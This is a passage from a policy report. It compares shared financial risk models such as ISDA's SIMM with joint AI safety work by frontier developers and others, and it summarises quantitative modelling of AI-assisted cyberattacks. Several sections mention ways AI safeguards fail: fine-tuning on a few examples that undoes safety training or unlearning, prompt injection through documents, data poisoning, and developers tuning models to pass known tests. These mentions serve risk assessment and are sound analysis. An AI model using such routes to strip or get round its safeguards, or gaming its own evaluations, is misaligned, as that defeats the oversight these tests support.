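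These thresholds allow some shortfalls to go uncovered. Suppose two firms hold €60m of margin against a portfolio and the back-test shows that they needed €80m. The €20m shortfall is a third of what they hold. They must report it to ISDA, but they don't have to add any collateral because it is below the threshold.

ISDA's *Governance Framework* (2017) explains how failures reported by individual firms can lead to changes in the formula. ISDA anonymizes the reports and looks for problems that many firms share. A forum of users recommends changes by consensus, an executive committee approves or rejects them, and an outside party validates the yearly recalibration. Regulators get at least 60 days' notice of any material change.

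This reaches the seventh rung on the ladder of sharing, a common threshold for action, because dealers have agreed both how to measure a shortfall and when a firm must act on it. Regulators had already made margin compulsory and set the 99% standard, which left the dealers to agree on how to meet it.

### Who checks a model that everyone uses?

Supervisors normally approve models bank by bank. This is awkward for SIMM, which no single bank or national supervisor can change. And banks may assume that ISDA is looking after it.

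Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found signs of this in 2022. In *PRA's review of the use of the SIMM model*, Mackinnon, Bailey and Benjamin (2022) told large banks that relying mainly on ISDA might leave some counterparties with too little margin. The banks were responsible for fixing the model if it performed badly on their portfolios, just as they would be with a model they had built. The officials also expected problems with hedge funds, which were about to come under the rules. Large banks had helped write SIMM, and it had mostly been used for portfolios like theirs. The funds were likely to hold different risks, including some that the formula left out.

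The industry had used SIMM for almost ten years before the European Union had a central validator for it. EBA's *Validation of pro forma-initial margin models* explains that the European Banking Authority (EBA) now validates the model's design, calibration and coverage for the whole bloc, while firms still need authorisation from their own supervisors. The EBA (2026) began this work on 1 March and expected to issue its first decision in the last quarter of the year. In August it also proposed regular reporting on the model's performance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA consults on reporting framework for validation and monitoring* (2026).

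### A published formula that is not open source

Anyone can download SIMM's formula, risk weights and correlations, and the Basel Committee and IOSCO consider the documents good enough for market participants to replicate the model. But ISDA holds a US patent on the model. Under the notice on the first page of the method, people may only use, revise or distribute it for their own commercial transactions or under a written licence.

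ISDA described the model as proprietary when it launched the licensing programme (Mondo Visione, *ISDA Announces SIMM Licensing Program*, 2015). The following year it added an annual fee to pay for maintenance and recalibration. Under ISDA's 2021 licensing guide, every user still needed a licence. Firms that had come under the margin rules before September 2020, generally the largest, paid a fee, while those that came under the rules from September 2021 onwards did not.

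The Open Source Risk Engine, which the software firm Quaternion released in 2016, can compute SIMM, and anyone may inspect and change its code. Rights to the formula are separate, and ISDA requires a licence from any company that offers commercial services based on SIMM, including calculation and back-testing.

The restriction has a good reason, since two firms might again calculate different numbers if anyone could publish an altered SIMM. But it also means that outsiders can read the shared framework and not adapt it. AI developers would have less reason to impose such a limit, because their assessments do not have to match to the dollar, and a researcher who finds a better test should be able to publish it.

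### Does a common model make everyone wrong together?

The main objection to a shared framework is that a single mistake in it affects everyone who uses it. If ten banks use the same model, they may also all react to its mistake in the same way on the same day, whereas the mistakes in ten different models may partly cancel out.

This could happen with RiskMetrics. Suppose the bank with $100m of shares caps its value-at-risk at $1.65m. After the 3% fall, it has to sell about $15m of shares to get back under the limit. Other banks with the same method, data and kind of limit also have to sell. Their sales push prices down further, which raises measured volatility and forces more sales.

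In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), Jon Danielsson, Paul Embrechts and colleagues objected that value-at-risk models treat market risk as unaffected by banks' own behaviour. This is a poor assumption, especially in a crisis, because banks that sell to reduce their risk can push prices down further.

Evidence from banks' trading was more reassuring, at least before 2008. In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007), Philippe Jorion examined the trading revenues of US commercial banks and found a fair amount of diversification among them. Banks can measure risk in the same way and still hold different positions. The danger is greatest when they also hold similar positions, and that similarity may not be visible in calm years.

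The Gaussian copula is the best-known example of a shared formula in the 2008 crisis. In 2000, David Li, who worked at the company spun off from JP Morgan, proposed using it to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together. Banks and rating agencies used versions of it for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many debts and sell them in slices. The safest slice loses money only if a large share of the debts go bad, so its value depends heavily on the correlation between them.

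In the simplest version, each debt in a very large pool has the same chance of default, p, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The chance that more than a share x of the debts default is:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) ÷ √ρ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Suppose each debt has a 5% chance of default. The chance that more than a fifth of them default is about 0.4% with a correlation of 0.1, and about 4.3% with a correlation of 0.3. The average number of defaults is the same in both cases, but the supposedly safe slice is more than ten times as likely to lose money at the higher correlation. If the true correlation was 0.3, investors who all assumed 0.1 would have underestimated this risk at the same time.

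It is less clear that the formula caused the crisis. The actuaries' professional body, IFoA (2022), says that mispriced CDOs helped cause it, but lenders had also made bad loans and been paid for making them. Donald MacKenzie, in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), puts much of the blame on how organisations divided the work. At the rating agencies, separate groups assessed mortgage-backed securities and CDOs, so a CDO made of mortgage-backed securities went through two evaluations that were inconsistent with each other. Bankers exploited this inconsistency on a huge scale. A shared AI assessment carries a similar risk, because a developer that knows exactly how a test works can aim to pass it without making its model safer.

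SIMM provides more direct evidence of shared error. In February 2020, before the Covid-19 shock, losses at the firms that regulators surveyed exceeded margin in less than 1% of cases, consistent with the 99% standard. In March the rate was over 5%, and the average excess rose from less than $5m to more than $100m. By April the rate had fallen below 2%.

The next version made matters worse in places by lowering some risk weights just after a period of extreme volatility. Firms used it throughout 2021, but ISDA had calibrated it on data that ended in December 2019, after a long calm. A bank with its own model might have corrected this within weeks, but SIMM's users had to wait for a new common version or agree on extra margin one portfolio at a time. ISDA and the firms later agreed not to lower weights in such circumstances, and then moved to recalibrating twice a year.

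A drawback of faster updates is that when everyone recalibrates at once, they may all need more collateral, possibly in the middle of a crisis. Decreases can be just as large. *Simm casts off Covid pain for $40 billion IM reprieve* estimated that an update in December 2024, which dropped a volatile period from 2020, could release at least $40 billion of collateral.

Separate models don't fully solve the problem either, because bad estimates can still spread through competition. The IFoA points out that a firm whose flawed model underestimates risk can lower its prices, and rivals that cut theirs to compete may weaken themselves too.

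### How to limit common error

One remedy is to run several risk models on a shared platform, as Oasis allows. SIMM cannot work this way because the two dealers in a trade need to agree on one margin figure, but an AI framework could, since two teams can assess the same AI model by different methods and publish both results.

SIMM relies more on letting firms depart from the standard. The multipliers and additions two dealers agree on can only increase the margin, so a firm that distrusts the formula can be more careful but not less. This seems a sensible rule for AI developers to copy, though the PRA's findings suggest many firms will do only what the common standard requires unless a regulator pushes them.

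The third safeguard is to back-test the method and publish the results. SIMM falls short here because its quarterly monitoring report goes only to users and supervisors. The formula is public, so outsiders can calculate the margin it would require, but they cannot see how often that margin has been too low.

Mackinnon and colleagues objected that the main test largely reused the data that had set the risk weights, which is like examining students on questions they have already practised. The test also ignored risks that the formula left out. Under the 2024 rules, firms must also act when a missing risk causes a large shortfall in actual gains and losses.

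Dealers have plenty of results to test their risk models against. Losses should exceed a sound 99% model's estimate on two or three days in 250, so a year or two of results is usually enough to identify a badly wrong model. Users of an AI framework, like users of a hurricane model, would have to check smaller predictions instead, such as whether an AI model judged unable to carry out an attack can later do so with better tools.

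## What have competing AI developers written together so far?

Competing AI developers have published a good deal together, but nothing that works like the dealers' margin formula or the insurers' calculation engine. Most of their joint writing on catastrophic risk comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, and mainly describes what members already do. Other groups have published specifications, test questions and code that anyone can use, mostly to address everyday harms such as hate speech or to protect AI systems from attackers.

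### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one director from each of the six companies, most of them from policy or governance jobs. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The board has nobody from xAI or any Chinese developer, so the Forum represents only some of the competing developers.

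It is also small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

Working groups prepare at least some of the texts. The biology group met regularly with experts from inside and outside the member companies, and those meetings fed into three briefs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes publication "following careful review", which is much vaguer than ISDA's procedure for changing SIMM. But the Forum may not need a stricter procedure for the texts it has published so far, because they mostly describe approaches that members use or have considered. A company can agree to such a description without changing its practices.

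When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its series of technical reports in April 2025, it had the more ambitious aim of harmonising how companies apply their safety frameworks, so that outsiders could meaningfully compare companies' assurances. The Forum's *Publications* lists five technical reports and 18 shorter briefs published by the end of July 2026. The four reports from 2025 cover the main steps of a company safety framework, from choosing the risks to bringing in outside assessors.

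### Common dangers, different baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for which risks belong in a company safety framework. They are much the same as OpenAI's. One is that the model must increase the danger beyond what is already possible with existing tools such as search engines.

Three areas qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes models that pursue aims their developers did not intend and models that automate AI research. Every member's policy covers at least two of the three.

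The Forum also separates two decisions: whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if so, whether the risk that remains after adding safeguards is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

The six companies therefore share most of a vocabulary and a list of risks, the two lowest rungs of the ladder, but they have not agreed on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage, while OpenAI's own policy sets the threshold at hundreds of billions.

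A more serious gap concerns the baseline against which a company judges its model's added risk. A static baseline consists of the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2023, and is never updated. A marginal baseline consists of whatever is available at the time, including rivals' models. The Forum sees problems with both. A static baseline can hold back a careful company while careless rivals go ahead. A marginal one allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. If the rule let each new model raise the chance of an attack by 5% over the existing level, ten models in a row could raise it by 63% without any developer breaking the rule.

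By June 2025, members had made different choices:

| Company | Baseline or condition in its policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment, before safeguards |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download |
| Meta | Outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models |
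| Amazon | "Material" help beyond public research and existing tools |
| Google | Adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without them, but must say so publicly and stay stricter than the rival |

Two companies could follow the report and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a rival has already released an open-weight model that gives novices real help with a known pathogen, and a new model would give them the same help. The new model adds nothing under Meta's or Microsoft's approach, but it may well cross the threshold when compared with the tools of 2023.

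The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question. It mentions one solution, in which each company promises to be at least as strict as the current norm and all of them share enough about their safeguards to establish what that norm is. This would stop one company from falling behind the others, but it would not help if the norm itself were too low.

Frontier Model Forum members have come closest to a common threshold in biology. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. The brief is only guidance, so each company decides for itself, and their biology thresholds still differed when METR compared them in December 2025.

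*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's fifth technical report, extends the series to cyberattacks, which every member's policy names as a key risk. It acknowledges that it is hard to set thresholds for cyber risk and to tell when a model has reached one. Each firm decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI made both decisions for Astra six months after the report came out.

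### Three ways to test a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) comes closest to a common assessment method. It describes three kinds of assessment.

| Assessment | What testers do | What would clear a model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare its benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe | It scores lower, or it scores about the same and gets the same safeguards |
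| Bottleneck | Test for a skill whose absence stops most attackers, such as laboratory technique | It cannot supply the skill |
| Threat simulation | Have novices carry out a safe imitation of an attack, some with the model and some without | Novices with the model do no better |

Companies can use these in sequence, moving to the next kind if the previous one does not show that the model is safe. Comparing benchmark scores takes few resources and works for models behind the frontier. A framework for catastrophic risk most needs to assess models that are clearly more capable than any before them, but comparing scores can't show that these are safe because no equally capable model has already been judged safe.

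The Forum's most useful guidance is about how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities. Ordinary safety training can hide these abilities, so the Forum recommends testing a version that rarely refuses, possibly with extra training in the dangerous skill. It also recommends that testers consider what resources a real attacker could have and leave a margin for better techniques, which often appear soon after a release. The Forum warns that a model that fails a bottleneck test today may pass it with next year's tools, and that attackers may combine two models that each lack a different skill.

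Each company still chooses its own benchmarks, how much effort to put in, and what score counts as dangerous. The Forum accepts that different methods may be equally valid if they rigorously connect evidence to a conclusion about safety. That is reasonable while the science is young, but it makes the companies' assessments hard to compare.

In a threat simulation with 80 novices, half of whom can use the model, 12 of the 40 with access might complete the steps, compared with 6 of the 40 without it. The success rate would be twice as high with the model (30% versus 15%), but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 33. One company could report that its model doubled novices' chances, and another could report no statistically significant effect. Both reports would be reasonable and consistent with the Forum's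 guidance.

Even standard benchmarks do not solve the problem because, as the Forum points out, developers may run and score them differently. Their published reports also make it hard for outsiders to adjust for these differences. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses a reporting standard called STREAM to examine the documentation for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports, all from Forum members, were among the most detailed of spring 2025, yet each included useful details that the other two left out.

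### Safeguards and outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five types. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically, restrict who may use the model, or help governments and others prepare their own defences.

The report describes several weaknesses of these methods. Removing all the biology that could help a weapon-maker would also make a model much less useful for vaccine research. A user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Developers can try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others may be able to restore that knowledge by training the model on a small set of examples.

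For these reasons the Forum recommends several layers of protection, tested both separately and together. Each company chooses its own layers and decides how much remaining risk to accept. One member might rely mainly on refusals and filters and another on strict control of access, and both would be following the report. To tell which was safer, outsiders would need a common measure, such as how often skilled attackers get past the safeguards within a fixed number of hours.

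Outside assessors could supply some of this evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways companies can use them: to check the company's own work, to test the model with methods the assessors choose, or to add expertise the company lacks. Checking may mean rerunning tests, reviewing whether they measure the right thing, or examining the company's whole argument that a model is safe. For example, if a developer reports that its model is just below a threshold for automating AI research, an assessor might repeat the tests behind that claim. To do so, the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which can be hard to obtain.

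The company decides whether and when to bring in an assessor, and how much access to give. The Forum says assessors' results are difficult to compare because assessors have no common technical standards and design their studies differently. An outside assessor can therefore confirm that a company has applied its own method properly, but this doesn't make the method comparable with a rival's. Results would be more comparable if a single assessor ran the same tests on several companies' models, with similar access to each.

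### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's founders have also paid others to develop tests. They set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum puts the fund's total size at $12 million. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, but it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

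The grants paid for a test of practical virology knowledge and a set of about 1,000 prompts that the firm Nemesys Insights wrote on bacterial threats. The set's release was waiting for a review of whether the prompts might be dangerous. Rivals share the cost of such tests, but independent researchers write them, which may suit everyone because a company has less opportunity to shape a test in favour of its own model.

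### Open tests for everyday harm

AILuminate is a better example of a test that rivals have written together. Its publisher, MLCommons, is a consortium known for benchmarks of AI hardware, and engineers from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies worked on it with academics. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024. It covers twelve categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
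- suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or law

The full test has 24,000 prompts. MLCommons offers half of them for practice and keeps the other half hidden. A group of AI evaluators judges whether each answer breaks the rules for its category. MLCommons then compares the model's rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system built from small open-weight models.

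| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference system answers 2% of the prompts unsafely, a model that answers 0.8% unsafely is graded "very good", one at 2.5% "good" and one at 7% "poor". Two companies that submit the same model should get nearly the same grade, which none of the Forum's reports can ensure. The testing software is openly licensed under Apache 2.0, and a sample of 1,200 practice prompts under Creative Commons Attribution. MLCommons has since added a French version, and in October 2025 it added an early version of a benchmark for jailbreaks.

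AILuminate is of little use for assessing catastrophic risk, even though one of its categories is indiscriminate weapons. It measures whether a chatbot gives an answer it should have refused, not whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon. A catastrophic risk assessment should flag a powerful model that can give expert help to someone who gets past its refusals, but AILuminate would give that model a better grade than a weak one that readily offers useless instructions.

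The Coalition for Secure AI has published an open list of risks, which it calls a risk map. Google contributed the original material from its Secure AI Framework in 2025. The coalition formed in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards body unrelated to the insurers' Oasis. Its founding sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the coalition among the standards efforts in which the company still takes part.

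The map divides an AI system into its data, infrastructure, model and application. For each part it lists what attackers might do, such as poison the training data, steal the model's weights or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. It links every risk to possible controls and to whoever should apply them, either the company that makes the model or the one that uses it. The coalition keeps the map on GitHub as structured text under open licences, so anyone can adapt it and software can read it. The map contains no test of a model's abilities. Most of it concerns protecting AI systems from attackers, although stolen weights would matter for catastrophic risk too.

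### Appia's specifications

The Appia Foundation has a much broader membership. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many shared software projects, announced it on 17 June with 13 members. Three of them, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are frontier developers. The others include the chip designer Arm, manufacturers such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, the payments company Mastercard, firms that assess AI systems, and Armilla AI, which insures such systems.

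Members plan to write specifications in two layers. One sets requirements for AI systems, building on international standards, and the other covers how to assess systems against them. Each company would have to provide evidence only for the part it controls. If a developer shows that its model meets certain criteria, a bank that builds a lending tool on the model can reuse that evidence and assess only what it has added, though it remains accountable for its own tool.

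Reusing evidence would save a lot of repeated work, but it is less safe when the evidence is about dangerous capabilities, because a bank's customers might give the model tools it did not have when the developer tested it. The Forum's report on capability assessments suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, and a specification for catastrophic risk would probably need a similar limit.

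According to the Appia Foundation, all members can join the working groups that write its specifications, and anyone can use the results for free. Some specifications will refer to standards that users may have to obtain separately. The foundation says that meeting a specification is a technical result and does not prove that a company has obeyed the law. It launched without a finished text and was still drafting its specifications in June.

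The French technology site Clubic reported in *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* that one group was working on the EU's AI Act from the start. It also observed that the founders were writing rules they would have to follow themselves. Appia plans an advisory board with academics, governments and civil society, but only members write the specifications.

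It is not yet clear how much Appia will do about catastrophic risk. Its executive director, Craig Shank, introduced it by talking about AI decisions on loans, schools and jobs. OpenAI also wants it to carry over lessons from frontier testing. In separate guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI says a frontier assessment should disclose the system tested, the tools it had, how testers drew out its abilities, the resources they used and how they checked the results. An open specification that required even these five things would make developers' results easier to compare.

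### A framework for open-weight models

In November 2026, Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). It begins with the fact that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and loses most of its ability to monitor users, block them or fix a fault.

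The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the process. It takes its thresholds from a more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that also trains models. The thresholds are red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. They cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

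Tse and colleagues then consider how much extra caution an open-weight release needs. They use four factors: the deployment environment (E), the people or events that could trigger harm (T), the model's dangerous capabilities (C) and society's resilience (R). A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The factors have no units or weights, so nobody can calculate the threshold, and the framework recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. The framework still clearly implies that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

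Under the testing method, developers should attack their own model before release, for instance by training it for biological or cyber misuse, and then measure what it can do. They should compare the result with existing tools and closed models to find the added risk. They should retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release.

There are good reasons to test for the worst case. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Other researchers broke leading unlearning methods by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer, but users can still supply the missing information.

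A developer uses the results to place the model in one of three zones. The developer can release a green model's weights in full, but should restrict a yellow model or release it in stages, perhaps starting with vetted researchers, and should suspend the release of a red model. In August, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave the model to vetted security partners for testing, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

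Society's resilience is hard to assess for open-weight models, because the framework refers to "the receiving society" but people can download a model in any country. A developer that took this seriously would have to consider the countries least able to cope with an attack, and might then find very few powerful models safe to release. Two developers could easily disagree on this point alone and put the same model in different zones.

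The framework does not really count as joint work by rivals, because Z.AI was the only developer that took part. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.AI. Still, Concordia AI has now written frameworks with two organisations that train models, and the second builds on the first. A neutral co-author can carry a method from one developer to another without the two having to negotiate. If a competitor such as DeepSeek or Alibaba adopted the text and helped revise it, "shared framework" would be a much better description.

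### Where the joint work stands on the ladder

No item here meets all four conditions of being open, written by competing developers, about catastrophic risk, and ready to run. AILuminate meets three, at least for its software and sample prompts, but it mainly measures everyday harm. The Forum's reports address catastrophic risk, but a company would have to design its own tests before applying them.

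| Work | Highest rung | Written by rivals? | Open? | About catastrophic risk? | Ready to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's technical reports | 3, method, in outline | Yes | Free to read | Yes | No |
| Forum's biosafety brief | 7, threshold, as guidance only | Yes | Free to read | Yes | No |
| Tests paid for by the AI Safety Fund | 5, data | No, but rivals helped pay | Restricted or awaiting review | Yes | Some |
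| AILuminate | 5, data | Yes, with academics | Software and a sample of prompts | One category in twelve | Yes |
| Coalition for Secure AI's risk map | 2, list of risks | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| Appia's specifications | 3, method, planned | Yes, with other industries | Planned | Not yet clear | No, still in draft at launch |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework | 7, threshold, left to judgement | No, one developer | Free to read | Yes | No |

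## Can catastrophe modelling be applied to frontier AI?

A hurricane model gives an insurer a loss in dollars and the chance of suffering it, but the tests that AI developers run on their models give neither. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a dangerous ability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. The harm also depends on who uses the AI model, whom they attack and how strong the target's defences are. A risk model would trace each step from the ability to the harm.

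Researchers at SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' safety frameworks, have designed a method for building such risk models and tried it on cyberattacks. Their work suggests that AI misuse fits the structure of a catastrophe model fairly well, but that there are few reliable numbers to put into it.

### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues published the six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025). They intend it for modelling risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

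The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks produced 560 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military system, and favoured attacks that have happened often or that AI seems likely to change.

In the second step, they break each scenario into four quantities:

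expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

An attack usually has several stages. If all of them must succeed, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Dividing an attack into more stages makes it easier to see where AI helps, but it can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole.

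Third, the modellers use incident reports, past cases and statistics to estimate all four quantities for a world without AI help, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot planted errors.

The fourth step is to choose evidence of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues considered trials that compare people working with and without AI, attacks by expert testers, and reports of real incidents. They chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any model. A suitable benchmark has realistic tasks relevant to the scenario, a fixed scoring method, and many tasks that the best models still fail. The modellers also rank the tasks by difficulty.

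In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the scenario. For each of about five tasks, they imagine an AI model that reliably solves that task and easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate each quantity for attackers with full access to that model. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group discusses the answers, and then everyone estimates again. A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

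Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing values at random many times and recording the spread of results. The modellers first turn each expert's range into a probability curve. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the curve is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

For example, if the curve runs from 40 to 160 groups and peaks at 70, the mean is 80. In each draw, the computer takes every input from the same expert, so it never mixes one person's high estimate with another's low one.

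Once the experts have finished, a developer can enter a new model's benchmark score and get an estimate of the harm. This makes the method well suited to sharing. Rival developers could pay once for the scenarios and the experts' time, and each could then enter its own test results privately, much as insurers run their own portfolios through the Oasis engine.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, without AI help, 50 criminal groups each make 2 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack. Of these attempts, 5% succeed, and each success costs $4m. The expected harm is:

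50 × 2 × 0.05 × $4m = $20m a year

With AI help, 80 groups make 3 attempts each and 8% succeed:

80 × 3 × 0.08 × $4m = $76.8m a year

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Yearly harm if only this input changes | What a capability assessment could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 50 | 80 | $32m | Little, since it depends on motives, money and fear of arrest |
| Attempts per group | 2 | 3 | $30m | Something, since tests can measure the time a model saves |
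| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | $32m | Most, since tests can measure ability at each stage |
| Cost of a success | $4m | $4m | $20m | Little, since it depends mainly on the victim |

The increases in the number of groups and the chance of success each multiply the harm by 1.6, and the increase in the number of attempts multiplies it by 1.5. Together they almost quadruple the harm. A company that considered only whether its model helps attacks succeed would estimate the increase in harm at $12m instead of $56.8m.

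A capability assessment is most useful when it covers the stage that holds attackers back. The 5% chance of success might come from three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%. If AI raises the 25% to 40%, the overall chance becomes 8%. AI can raise the overall chance much less by helping with a stage that attackers already pass 90% of the time.

Experts would give ranges for these inputs, and the result can change depending on which values are used. In the next table, one input varies at a time while the others stay at their values for the case with AI help.

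| Input | Invented range | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 50 to 160 | $48m to $154m |
| Attempts per group | 2 to 4 | $51m to $102m |
| Chance of success | 6% to 10% | $58m to $96m |
| Cost of a success | $2m to $10m | $38m to $192m |

The amount of harm a success would cause now matters most, while the chance of success, which tests can inform best, matters least. A developer could therefore run excellent capability assessments and still be very unsure about the harm.

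Expected harm also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare disasters. An average of $20m a year could mean five $4m attacks every year, or a 1-in-500 chance each year of a single $10bn disaster. Insurers distinguish these cases with the exceedance probability, but Murray and colleagues' simulation does not calculate one. It measures the experts' uncertainty about the average, but not how much the harm varies from year to year. The researchers acknowledge that this probably understates the total when a few extreme events cause much of the harm. They recommend modelling such events separately, and for catastrophic risk that model would be the most important one.

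### The trial on nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It measured AI ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

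The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Each expert had up to 50 estimates to make in each of two rounds, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability. Between rounds, they discussed their disagreements in a workshop led by people with strong forecasting records.

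Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between the human and simulated experts' estimates.

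| | Human experts | AI-simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Similar spread at every level of AI ability | Within 6% of the human figures on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | Much wider spread, which grew with AI ability | Up to 70% lower than the human figures |
| Increase in total harm | Much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten | Smaller |
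| Effect of a more capable AI | Harm always rose | Harm sometimes fell |
| Uncertainty about total harm | Extreme outcomes gained weight as AI ability grew | No clear pattern |

The last two rows are worrying. Under the terms of the question, an AI that can solve a harder task can also solve all the easier ones, so it should never be less useful to an attacker than one that can solve only the easier tasks. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because one AI model played all five.

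The human experts' estimates also had problems. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less confident and should give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 (almost none) to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

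In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher when attackers used the best AI of October 2025, with the largest increase in the phishing scenario. Expected harm rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single input explained the increases across all scenarios.

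In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time would slow down or mislead such skilled attackers. But part of the reduction arose because the experts often gave a narrower, more symmetrical range where the baseline had a long upper tail. If the curve in the earlier example ran from 50 to 90 groups instead of 40 to 160, its mean would fall from 80 to 70, even though the most likely value stayed at 70.

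Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the figures can help with making comparisons and setting priorities. The comparisons also need care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts with no human panel to check them against.

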